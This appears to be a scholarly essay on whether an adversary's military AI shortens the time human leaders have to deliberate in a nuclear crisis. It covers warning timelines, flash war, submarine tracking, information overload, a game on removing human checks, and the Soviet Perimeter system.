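# Time pressure on human crisis decision makers facing an automated adversary

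## Who decides in a nuclear crisis, and how long they have

Leaders in a military crisis have to decide whether to use force with incomplete information. Nuclear weapons make this problem acute, because a missile can cross the world in half an hour and nobody can call it back. Artificial intelligence (AI) may make it worse, because armed forces are adopting software that picks out targets, sifts intelligence and drafts plans faster than human staffs can. A state may therefore face an automated adversary, meaning an opponent whose warning, analysis, planning or weapons depend heavily on AI, even if people still approve its actions. Leaders facing such an opponent may have less time to think, and the person whose job is to check a decision to use force may approve it without scrutiny.

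How seriously to take that fear depends partly on what takes up the time in a crisis now. Nuclear warning has the best public timetable, though nearly all of it is American.

### From the first signal to the launch order

In the United States, the President has sole authority to order a nuclear launch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Generals and cabinet members can advise, but neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order.

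The sequence begins when satellites detect the infrared heat of a missile's engine. US satellites can do this within seconds of a launch anywhere on the planet, according to the analyst William Alberque in Gulf Times. A usable report takes longer. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016), which argues against keeping missiles on high alert, allows up to three minutes for detection. China's satellites seem to work at a similar pace. The U.S. Department of Defense (2025) writes that they can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes.

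Next, people have to work out whether the signal is real. A 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces, divides warning into three jobs, according to *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026). Detection picks the event out of background noise such as solar glare, discrimination establishes whether the missile threatens US interests, and notification passes the result to command centres. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress ordered, explains that for an attack on the United States, two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics must agree, typically infrared satellites and radar. Ground radar cannot see a missile until it climbs above the horizon, so the second confirmation comes later than the first. According to the Union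 of Concerned Scientists, the staff have three or four minutes to judge the warning and pass it up. In two past false alarms, staff reportedly took eight minutes and lost their posts for it.

If the warning is not dismissed, officers set up an emergency conference that links the President with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Strategic Command, who explains the options for retaliation. The Union of Concerned Scientists says this briefing lasts a minute at most. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command who wanted to end prompt launch, wrote in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018) that it can last as little as 30 seconds in some high-threat situations. He also reported that in exercises and real incidents the call often failed to reach key advisers in time, and that sometimes none of them joined, leaving the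 President alone with the head of Strategic Command.

The President then chooses, most likely from prepared plans in a satchel that a military aide keeps close by. The Pentagon's war room checks the President's identifying code, which takes seconds, then needs a couple of minutes to write and transmit the order. Blair estimates that Minuteman crews on land can finish their checklist in little more than a minute, so as many as 400 missiles could launch within five minutes of the President's decision, while submarines need about 15 minutes.

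All of this must happen within the flight time of the incoming missile, which is about 30 minutes from Russia to the United States. Submarines can fire from much closer, and their missiles can arrive in as little as 10 to 15 minutes (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2015). Regional missiles, which neighbours might fire at each other or at forces in the same theatre, arrive sooner still. The standard projectile formula, √(2R/g), where R is the range and g is the acceleration due to gravity, gives a flight time of about five minutes over 500 kilometres and seven and a half over 1,000. These figures are rough because the formula ignores the engine's burn, air resistance and the Earth's curvature.

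Short flight times for regional missiles have already changed how warning works. Hayes recounts that theatre commanders adopted a strategy they call "assured" warning, in which they put speed first and accept more false reports. In peacetime, an operator in the theatre system must take two separate actions to release a warning message. In a crisis, the site commander may cut that to one. Time pressure was enough to loosen this small safeguard even without an AI adversary.

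Estimates differ on how many minutes all this leaves the President. The Congressional Research Service reports an estimate of less than 10. The Union of Concerned Scientists says at most 12 and probably much less, while Blair gives six or less for some high-threat situations. *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, by the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, gives the lowest figure, two to three minutes at best. These estimates assume roughly the same attack, so much of the spread must come from which steps each one subtracts. NTI, a Washington security organisation, subtracts only the launch procedures from a 30-minute flight and gets 18 to 28 minutes for warning and decision together. Nobody has timed a real attack. Some of the lower numbers come from people who want to abolish prompt launch, but the Congressional Research Service, which takes no side, also reports a figure below 10 minutes.

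### Deliberation time

A short formula keeps these quantities apart:

D = W − (s + v + t)

The warning window, W, is the time between the first sign of an attack or hostile move and the moment when a response would come too late. Detection takes s, verification takes v, and sending and carrying out orders takes t. Leaders have the remaining time, the deliberation time D, to think and consult.

Some round numbers, purely as an illustration: let W be 30 minutes, s 2, v 5 and t 5. Then D is 30 − 12, or 18 minutes. Against a submarine's missile with a W of 15, the same steps leave 3. The window has halved but D has fallen by five-sixths, because detecting, checking and sending orders take as long as before. With a regional missile and a W of 8 the answer is minus 4, which means that the leader cannot decide anything before impact and must either absorb the strike or have settled the response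 beforehand. (The 18 minutes is more generous than the published estimates, presumably because it takes further minutes to find the leader and set up the call, and because missiles must be clear of their silos some time before the warheads arrive.)

A shortage of time is inherent when it comes from outside facts such as flight time, and induced when an organisation creates it through its own demand for speed. W depends on the response being considered as well as on physics. If the response is to fire missiles from silos, the window closes when the attacking warheads hit the silos. Submarines at sea are very hard to find, so their missiles can be fired later. A state that can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate has a second-strike capability, and its leaders can in principle let the window for the silo missiles close and take days to decide how to respond. Chambers and colleagues conclude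 that the United States would feel use-or-lose pressure mainly over its silo missiles, because submarines on patrol survive and bombers can usually move. But they add that a President who doubted that he or she, or the communications network, would survive the first wave might feel pressed to order a strike even with the submarines safe.

Launch on warning is the choice to fire after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands, so the missile's flight time limits how long a person has to decide. During the Carter administration, the science adviser Richard Garwin thought the option strengthened deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later a Reagan official, attacked it in the press (National Security Archive, 2019). The Council on Foreign Relations summarises much the same debate today. Critics say that deciding within minutes invites miscalculation, and defenders answer that a president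 with survivable forces is not obliged to decide that quickly.

According to Chambers and colleagues, American policy across several administrations has been not to rely on the option of a counterstrike before the enemy's warheads detonate. Blair quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, as saying that planners nonetheless built a process that drove the President towards launching. These accounts can both be true, because policy can differ from what officers rehearse. China is moving towards the same option. The U.S. Department of Defense describes new Chinese warning satellites, large radars and more than 100 silos probably loaded with missiles, all of which it links to this kind of counterstrike.

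When D is small, a state can also move the decision away from its leader. Predelegation gives lower commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did this extensively, Blair (2014) writes, and the United States rolled the practice back when the Cold War ended. Soviet leaders would not give their officers this authority. Instead, they dug deep bunkers and built what Blair calls a "dead hand" apparatus, which automated retaliation. It was a kind of automated adversary, built long before modern AI out of fear that leaders would have no time to decide.

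### The slower clock of a political crisis

Most decisions in a nuclear crisis do not have to be made within minutes. Chambers and colleagues distinguish decisions that must be made in minutes from those that allow hours or a few days, and they describe three situations in which a President might want to use nuclear weapons quickly. In the situation they think most likely, an opponent has made a limited nuclear strike in a regional war. Pressure then builds over hours or days, with no fixed deadline, as the battle worsens, allies grow nervous and another strike remains possible. In the second, the President wants to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before they fire, which could leave minutes or hours if the warning is clear. Only the third, firing one's own missiles before an incoming attack destroys them, always means minutes, and they rate it the least likely and most dangerous of the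 three. They argue for keeping a prompt-launch capability, which may influence their ranking, but Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, also notes that leaders may in some cases have days or weeks.

Leaders must decide a few questions on the fast clock: whether the warning is real, whether to launch missiles from the silos before impact, and whether to rush the leadership to safety. Nearly all other decisions are on the slow clock, including whether to use nuclear weapons first, how to answer a limited strike, when to raise the alert level or send more submarines to sea, and what to tell the opponent. On the slow clock, committees of the National Security Council can meet and planners can write new options. Chambers and colleagues describe a President and staff who alternate between assessing the situation and revising the options, which gets harder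 to repeat as the time shrinks.

The days over which a crisis unfolds and the minutes available for a launch decision also affect each other. Sending submarines to sea early in a crisis relieves some of the pressure to launch missiles from silos later. The Union of Concerned Scientists warns that an alarm is easier to believe in the middle of a crisis. An automated adversary could affect either timescale, and it might affect the longer one without changing missile flight times, for instance by moving conventional forces faster than the other side's committees can meet.

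### People and machines in the chain

*Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) distinguishes two ways AI can enter a decision about force. The first is automated self-defence, in which a machine works out a response and carries it out, so two underwater drones, for example, might start a fight that nobody ordered. An autonomous weapon works this way at the level of single targets. Once a person switches it on, it selects and attacks them without a further human decision. The second is AI decision support, which is software that analyses information or proposes options while a person keeps the formal power to decide.

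AI is a nearer prospect for supporting decisions about nuclear weapons than for making them. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. In 2024, the American and Chinese presidents had agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan worried more about AI in adjacent intelligence and conventional military systems, where it could shape what leaders believe without their knowing it.

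Military writers classify these arrangements by the person's role. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until someone approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless the person supervising it intervenes. With the human out of the loop, no one approves or can intervene. Under these labels, a person can count as in the loop without having any chance to think. Meaningful human control is a stricter standard, which requires that a person have enough information, time and authority to judge a use of force, not merely approve it. A President with 30 seconds to accept or reject a machine's recommendation is in the loop but probably could not meet the stricter standard.

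Armed forces value speed for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. The US Air Force officer John Boyd described combat as a repeating cycle in which each side observes what is happening, orients itself by fitting the observations into a picture, decides, and acts. Each side aims to complete the cycle before its opponent does. The slower side acts on an outdated picture, and after several rounds it is only reacting. The warning sequence fits this cycle fairly well, with s as observing, v as much of orienting, D as deciding and t as acting. But Boyd's idea came from air combat, where a confused opponent loses the fight. In a nuclear crisis, a confused opponent still has its missiles, and the result may be inadvertent escalation, a rise in the level of conflict that neither side intended.

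Software that speeds up a state's own detection and verification gives its leaders more time to decide. An opponent that completes its own cycle faster may leave them less time, if its speed forces them to decide sooner. The first question is whether an opponent's AI shortens D. The second is whether a shorter D makes the human check fail, either because leaders judge worse in a hurry or because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available signs that it is wrong. A shorter D does not necessarily make the check fail, since a leader with six minutes instead of ten might still refuse to launch.

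## The case that an opponent's AI takes time from the other side

Anyone who argues that an opponent's AI shortens deliberation has to show how it does so other than by shortening missile flight times, since better software does not make a missile fly faster. In *When Speed Kills* (2019), the political scientist Michael Horowitz writes that autonomous weapons might unsettle deterrence because they can operate faster than people and because people have less control over what the weapons do in battle. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) covers military AI more broadly. He defines strategic stability as a condition in which neither side in a crisis feels pressure to strike first, so that any war is deliberate. He presents both alarming and reassuring arguments, and says that nobody yet has the evidence to settle the matter because armed forces have barely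 begun to bring modern AI into the nuclear domain.

Herbert Lin (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, lists three things an adversary might do with AI: interfere with a state's nuclear command systems, expose its leaders to disinformation, or make its nuclear forces easier to destroy. He does not include speed. Leaders would mostly lose time as a side effect of something else the opponent's AI does, so each mechanism needs its own assumptions.

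### Faster targeting and "flash war"

To strike a target, an armed force has to find it, identify it, assign a weapon and get the weapon there. AI helps with the first three steps much more than with the last. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argue in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) that the pace of AI-driven warfare could leave decision makers less time and make them more likely to misread events and overreact.

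How much of the warning window W this removes depends on what the defender sees first. Suppose a state can see an opponent preparing an attack six hours before launch, and the missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, so W is six and a half hours. If AI planning cuts the preparations to one hour, W falls to an hour and a half. The defender's committees lose five hours, although the missiles' flight time is still 30 minutes.

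Faster targeting could also leave the forces themselves less time to act. A missile crew on a truck survives by firing or driving away before the enemy can hit it. If the enemy needs 40 minutes to strike the truck after spotting it, the crew can probably ask headquarters for orders, but if that time falls to ten minutes, the crew may have to act without them.

An opponent's AI shortens the defender's warning time only if planning and targeting are the slow part of an attack and the defender could have seen the preparations. Often neither is true. Ships still have to sail and aircraft still have to refuel, and an opponent who could already attack by surprise takes no further warning time away by planning faster. The public evidence also concerns the attacker more than the defender. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that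 critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 said AI targeting might move too fast for the people who are supposed to check it. That concern is about the attacker's own controls, and it is not evidence of how long the other side had to respond.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official, develops a more extreme version, "flash war", in *Army of None* (2018). He models it on the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. In little more than half an hour, American share prices fell by about 9 per cent, driven partly by automated trading, and then recovered most of the loss. Prices in an important futures market stopped falling after the exchange's software suspended trading for five seconds.

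In a flash war, the weapons would react to each other as the trading programs did. One side's drone manoeuvres, the other side's software classes it as an attack and fires, and the first side's systems fire back. If each round takes two seconds and an officer needs two minutes to understand what is happening, 60 rounds pass before anyone can intervene. By then the fighting has started, and the leader can only decide whether to stop it. No outside authority can halt both armies the way an exchange can suspend trading.

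A flash war could happen only if both sides had let machines fire without approval and had enough weapons within reach to keep going. Many such exchanges would end early because drones run out of ammunition and reinforcements take hours to arrive. Cyberattacks have fewer physical limits. Nobody has observed a flash war, and the comparison with markets is only suggestive, because traders wanted their programs to trade thousands of times a day and no government wants its weapons to fire that often. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) nonetheless draws on the Cold War to argue that autonomous weapons would make crises less stable.

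Even a small, non-nuclear flash war can affect nuclear decisions. James Johnson, a scholar of AI and nuclear strategy, connects the two in War on the Rocks using the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance". A government may not be believed if it threatens to start a nuclear war outright, but it can take steps that make one more likely, and the side less willing to run the risk backs down. Such a contest can already lead states to stumble into war. Leaders can back down in time only if the danger grows slowly enough for them to notice. If machines escalate several times between one meeting and the next, leaders may pass the point at which they would have stopped.

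### Tracking launchers and submarines

AI-aided tracking could take far more time from leaders than faster targeting could, because it threatens the second-strike forces that let them wait. If leaders believe the opponent can find and destroy those forces, they must act before the forces are gone, and W shrinks from days to the flight time of the incoming weapons or less.

Horowitz describes how an opponent might find and destroy mobile missiles and submarines. On land, drones would watch the trucks that carry the missiles, while algorithms combined the drone images with other intelligence quickly enough to follow the trucks in nearly real time. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, would detect submarines as they passed. The US Navy's research office has already tried to build ocean datasets and train software to track better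 than people can. Precise conventional weapons would then destroy the targets. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a 2026 roundtable in the same journal, warns that this combination could put mobile nuclear forces at risk without the attacker using nuclear weapons first. That may make an attacker more willing to consider such a strike, and the other side more likely to fear one.

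An opponent's tracking system could shorten a state's deliberation time even if it does not work, provided the state's leaders think it does. An article from the research organisation RAND, which the World Economic Forum (2018) republished, warned that a system that seemed to see everything might convince an adversary that it could lose its ability to retaliate. Horowitz likewise thinks that leaders' beliefs about speed will influence them more than the reality.

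But the tracking has to be extremely good before a well-informed leader should worry. Suppose an attacker can destroy each mobile launcher with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all n launchers is pⁿ. If p is 0.95, the attacker has about a 60 per cent chance of destroying all of ten launchers. Against 100 launchers, the chance is about 0.6 per cent, and on average five survive. The independence assumption could fail badly, since a single cyberattack on the command network might disable every launcher at once. Still, the arithmetic fits the SIPRI researchers' judgement that large and varied arsenals will probably stay secure in the near term, while smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. They also think worry about American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up. A larger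 arsenal can give leaders more time to decide, because more of it is likely to survive an attack.

Horowitz gives practical reasons to doubt that an attacker would reach a p of 0.95. A launcher that has been found may move before its location reaches a weapon and the weapon arrives. The attacker has to find and hit every launcher at once, across a large country, while the crews try to hide. Underwater, small drones have limited power and communicate poorly, and watching even a few known passages would take a very large number of sensors.

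The war in Ukraine is the closest thing to an observed case. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to hit Russian strategic bomber bases and a nuclear early-warning radar, so AI-assisted conventional weapons can reach parts of a nuclear force. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the aerial attacks that might lead it to use nuclear weapons, which SIPRI links to Russian concern about such raids. But Russia did not respond to the raids with nuclear weapons, and there is no public sign that its leaders felt they had only minutes to decide. They still had their submarines and most of their land-based missiles.

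### Fear of losing a conventional war in hours

A leader might also fear losing on the conventional battlefield before anyone can think about nuclear weapons. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, spoke in 2015 of operating at "machine speed" to act faster than an opponent can decide and respond. NTI's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz's warning that a country fighting at this speed can lose faster as well as win faster.

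According to this argument, leaders expect that a war against an AI-enabled opponent could kill them or destroy their forces before they could make a reasoned decision about nuclear use. They therefore prepare in peacetime either to decide quickly, perhaps by adopting launch on warning, or to let others decide, perhaps through predelegation. Either choice protects them against paralysis, but in the next false alarm they would have only minutes to decide, or a colonel would decide in their place. The opponent's AI could cause this change years before a crisis.

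Launch on warning is designed for incoming missiles, so it makes sense as a response to the threat of conventional defeat only if leaders expect the conventional war to include strikes on their command posts or nuclear forces. Predelegation fits that fear better. But the fear would lead to either posture only if leaders believed an opponent could win within hours, and history gives them little reason to think a large country could be defeated that quickly. Horowitz also points out that nuclear states already plan for conventional defeat and for having little time, and that even a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence.

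His own exception is the overlap between conventional and nuclear systems, which specialists call entanglement. The SIPRI researchers give examples such as American early-warning satellites, which look for both nuclear and conventional attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers, which can carry either kind of warhead. An opponent might use AI to mount a sophisticated cyberattack on a dual-purpose satellite, intending only to blind conventional forces, and the other side might conclude that a nuclear strike is coming. Detection and verification then take longer just when the leader most wants an answer. This can lead to inadvertent escalation even if the conventional war is going slowly.

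How much such a mistake matters depends on how quickly a state can launch. According to SIPRI, Russia and the United States keep missiles ready to fire within minutes, while China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. Having to join the two first delays a launch. But that delay is becoming less reassuring in China's case, if the Pentagon is right about its loaded silos.

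### Too much information to check

An opponent can use up deliberation time without changing W. The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security specialist Herbert Lin argue this in a 2026 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, titled *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*. They describe warnings, images, reports and interpretations that arrive faster than people can digest them. Some may be false, and others true but misleading. Earlier that year, in *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, Lin worried that AI-made disinformation would overload analysts and shorten the time for decisions.

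The flood of reports increases the verification time v, because somebody has to check each one. If v doubles from 5 minutes to 10 in the earlier illustration, D falls from 18 minutes to 13 in the 30-minute window, and from 3 minutes to minus 2 in the 15-minute window. In a slower political crisis, the reports create a backlog. Analysts who receive fifteen reports an hour but can check only ten will have 30 unchecked reports after six hours, which is three hours' work.

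This argument assumes that the staff cannot safely ignore most of what arrives. They probably can when the decision is whether to launch, because faked videos do not change what radar shows. To do that, an opponent would have to get into the warning systems, which is harder. The flood of material seems more dangerous in the hours and days before, when leaders are working out what the opponent wants. The three scenarios in Lin's essay, which Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes as hypothetical, concern this longer period. In them, AI shapes perceptions, contaminates intelligence and muddles the signals that nuclear states send each other.

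Accurate reports can also take up time. In an imaginary exercise that Slovic and Lin describe, AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official sees the movement as possible preparations. The software has located the launchers, but someone still has to judge why they are moving. The SIPRI paper similarly distinguishes puzzles, which AI solves well by collating data, from mysteries such as an opponent's intentions, which it does not solve well. As AI solves puzzles faster, leaders have more mysteries to consider.

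Slovic and Lin also report a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults, which bears on what a leader might do with accurate information. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran and could choose a nuclear strike to end it sooner and save American troops. Support for the strike was 31.6 per cent in a group told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 per cent in a group told it would kill 2 million. Slovic uses the term "psychic numbing" for this failure of people's feelings to keep up with the numbers. When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent.

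Comparing the options made people reject the worst one, but it also made the smaller massacre look moderate, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that leaders with time to compare their options would choose better. The participants were ordinary citizens answering a survey, and Slovic and Lin mention neither a deadline nor AI in the design. The experiment supports their claim that accurate information is not enough, but it offers little evidence about the effect of having less time to decide.

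In at least one real incident, AI-assisted information prompted military planning. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated during the war with Iran in the spring of 2026 and falsely claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military had begun planning to intercept the ship. But the AI belonged to the United States, so the episode makes the danger of bad information more believable without showing that an opponent can create it on purpose.

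### Why both sides might remove the human pause

So far, one side has been fast and the other has had less time to decide. Both could come under time pressure if each responds to the other's speed by cutting its own checks. A small game shows when that would happen. Its payoffs are invented, and only their order matters.

Each side chooses whether to keep or remove the pause created by having a person in the loop. If only one side removes it, that side gains g from being faster and the other loses L from being slower. Each pause removed also raises the risk of an accidental war, which lowers each side's payoff by a. If both keep the pause, each gets 0. If only one removes it, that side gets g − a and the other gets −L − a. If both remove it, neither is faster and each gets −2a.

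The table uses a = 1 and lists the first side's payoff before the second's. An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone.

| Choices | Both forces vulnerable (g = 2, L = 5) | No gain from speed, but fear of being slower (g = 0, L = 5) | Both second strikes secure (g = 0, L = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the pause | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| First removes, second keeps | 1, −6 | −1, −6 | −1, −1 |
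| First keeps, second removes | −6, 1 | −6, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Both remove the pause | −2, −2 | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |
| Equilibrium in pure choices | Both remove | Both keep, or both remove | Both keep |

When both forces are vulnerable, each side does better by removing the pause, whatever the other side does. If both remove it, each gets −2, although each would get 0 if both kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a leader can understand it and still remove the pause.

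If speed brings no gain but slowness is still dangerous, the outcome depends on whether each side trusts the other to keep its human pause. Let q be the probability that the opponent has removed its pause. A side should remove its own when (1 − q)g + qL > a, which with these numbers means when q is above one in five. At exactly one in five a side is indifferent, which gives a further equilibrium in which both sides choose at random. A government that does not want to attack, and is 75 per cent sure that its opponent has kept its pause, would therefore still remove its own. Reassuring that government would be hard, because a human pause consists of software settings and office procedures, which satellites cannot photograph.

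When both sides have secure second strikes, neither gains by striking faster or loses by being slower. Only the risk of accidents remains, so both keep the pause. Horowitz's own thesis is similar, since he expects states confident of their second strike to take fewer risks with AI. Public behaviour is roughly consistent with this. According to SIPRI, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have said they intend to keep human control over nuclear use, although such promises are easy to make. A possible exception is Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would reportedly operate autonomously once deployed.

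Secure forces may not be enough to keep a leader from removing the pause if removing it has some other benefit. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, presumably because an opponent cannot hope that a machine will lose its nerve. If b is that benefit, the condition for removing the pause becomes (1 − q)g + qL + b > a, so a leader who values the threat more than they fear an accident would remove the pause even if every submarine were safe.

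The game also models the pause as a single choice, but armed forces can make that choice separately for different systems. A secure second strike reduces g and L for nuclear launch, but being faster is still an advantage in an air battle or an artillery duel. Two states could therefore keep people in charge of their nuclear weapons while removing people from decisions about the conventional systems around those weapons, including systems that share satellites, bases and launchers with the nuclear force.

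## The case that AI leaves the time unchanged or adds to it

Shanahan points out that many specialists who worry about AI in nuclear command also see ways it could make a crisis safer. An opponent's AI may shorten leaders' decision time less than the alarming arguments suggest, and a state's own AI may lengthen it.

### What sets the clock

An opponent's AI does not change the time that an intercontinental missile allows for a response. In *PONI Live Debate* (2025), an event on AI in nuclear command at the think tank CSIS, the space security specialist Sarah Mineiro said this time has "very little flex".

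Political choices affect how long leaders have to decide far more than faster analysis does. In the earlier illustration, software that detected and verified an attack instantly would add seven minutes to the 18 that leaders have. A government whose submarines are safe from attack could gain days by deciding not to fire its silo missiles before impact. If two rivals send missile submarines close to each other's coasts, the leaders on each side lose about 15 minutes, more than twice what the software would add.

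The argument is strong when a missile is already in flight, but Chambers and colleagues thought this was the least likely of their three situations. In a slower crisis, an opponent's faster planning can still shorten the time to decide by hours.

### Minutes back from faster warning

A state may not be able to change the flight time, but it can spend less of it on detection and checking. Mineiro wanted machines to process the sensor data, identify the object and work out its flight path, leaving people more of the half hour to consider the consequences of striking back. She admitted exaggerating her position a little for the debate, but others make the same argument. Horowitz writes that recognising a launch sooner could give people more time and allow slower, more analytical thinking. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official at the US National Security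 Council, says that a few minutes would matter a lot to a president choosing between striking back at once and riding out the attack.

The minutes AI saves matter more when the window is shorter. If AI cuts detection from two minutes to one and verification from five to three, while sending orders still takes five, then the time left to decide (D) in a 30-minute window rises by a sixth, from 18 minutes to 21. In a 15-minute window, it doubles from 3 minutes to 6.

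Software can shorten only the time that people and computers spend on analysis, not the wait for ground radar to confirm what satellites detected. To avoid that wait, a government would have to stop requiring the second sensor. AI might also save time in delivering orders. US Air Force and Space Force officials think it could help orders arrive quickly and securely, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*.

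The generals who have run the American nuclear force seem to have slower decisions in mind as well. In October 2024 Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said his command was developing AI tools to help leaders respond to "complex, time sensitive scenarios", as 404 Media's *Why the US General In Charge of Nuclear Weapons Said He Needs AI* reports. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* (2024), he said the next month that he wanted AI to sort surveillance data and keep track of his own forces, so that he could give the president options in minutes instead of hours. He also insisted that people would make the decision.

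Cotton was presumably thinking of a war or crisis in which planners have to write new options, since a missile attack does not leave hours for preparing them. The possible gain there is much larger than a minute of faster detection. If staff need four hours to prepare options and AI cuts this to ten minutes, the President and the National Security Council could spend nearly four more hours arguing about them, or they could act that much sooner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that participants at a workshop of 30 specialists feared AI analysis might encourage quicker decisions and so shorten the time it was meant to lengthen. It adds that nobody has tested AI against other ways of gaining decision time, some of which may be less risky.

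Cotton hoped AI would save time, but no one had measured such a saving. He also said superiority in AI would allow closer integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities, which he thought would strengthen deterrence. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World* (2025) reports this and describes his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, as continuing the push for technology. An opponent might see the integration Cotton favored as dangerous entanglement.

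### Confidence in a second strike

Horowitz questions whether armed forces would hand dangerous tasks to software they cannot trust, as fears about AI in nuclear command often assume. Modern armed forces test their systems strictly, and the difficulty of validating AI is already a major obstacle to its adoption in the American military. Political leaders also dislike limiting their own options, because they want to control how a conflict escalates. A force that feared a strike on its leadership might in theory automate its early warning completely, but Horowitz thinks this is becoming less likely as officers learn how algorithms fail.

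His central claim is that states confident in their second strike will take fewer risks with AI, because they have little reason to accept a system that is faster or can operate longer but is less reliable. Leaders on the other side would also benefit, because they would have less reason to fear a nuclear launch at machine speed.

The evidence for this is suggestive. American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about using AI in the core of the nuclear system. In 2016 the general in charge of US bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21, particularly for nuclear missions. Russia has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Horowitz links this to Russia's weaker conventional forces, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than states with safer arsenals.

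Russia does not fit the theory well, since it automated part of its command despite having a large arsenal with submarines and mobile missiles. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thinks Russia did this because its leaders did not trust their people to carry out a launch order, he told ChinaTalk, whereas the United States trusts its crews and would gain little from automation. Horowitz also suggests that autocrats may prefer machines to soldiers who might disobey. If so, a secure second strike will do little to keep a ruler who fears his own officers from automating.

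Recent American practice fits Horowitz's expectation, at least on the surface. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brought both opportunities and risks. Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit that argument in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* and report that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although some work continues, such as on the cybersecurity of nuclear command. They see China's 2024 commitment to human control as a valuable first step but think much remains to be done.

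The slow pace may be due to old technology as well as caution. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop noted that much of the American command system is too old to run modern AI, an obstacle that will shrink as the system is modernised. Meanwhile, Scharre and Depp write that the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis and operations, and has used it in the war with Iran. Using AI for these activities could speed up a conventional war.

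AI could also weaken the confidence on which Horowitz's theory depends. McGuire doubts that governments can count on submarines staying hidden even for the next five to ten years. Vaddi does not think transparent oceans are close, but says that even a 10 per cent increase in the risk to submarines could change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces. If McGuire is right, Horowitz's theory predicts that states will take more risks with AI.

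### Perimeter and the freedom to wait

The Soviet Union may have given its leaders more time by automating part of its retaliation. Perimeter, the "dead hand" that Blair described, entered service in 1985. It was meant to ensure that Soviet missiles would still launch if an American strike killed the leadership in Moscow.

Valery Yarynich, one of Perimeter's developers, described how it worked. The system normally lay dormant until a senior official switched it on in a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected them, it checked whether its communication links to the General Staff still worked. If the links worked and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, it shut down, on the assumption that someone in authority was alive. If the links were dead, it passed launch authority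 to the officers on duty in a deep bunker. They could then fire command rockets, which would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to the remaining missiles.

Yarynich thought Perimeter protected the world against a hasty decision. Without such a system, a leader who receives a doubtful warning can launch at once, perhaps by mistake, or wait and perhaps die before retaliating. A leader who has Perimeter can switch it on and wait. Nothing launches if the warning is false, because no explosions follow, and if it is true the retaliation goes ahead without the leader.

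Let p be the chance that the warning is real, M the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake, and N the harm, as the leader sees it, of being attacked and failing to retaliate. Launching immediately looks better than waiting only if pN > (1 − p)M. Perimeter brings N close to zero because retaliation no longer depends on the leader's survival, so waiting can be the better choice even when the warning is probably real.

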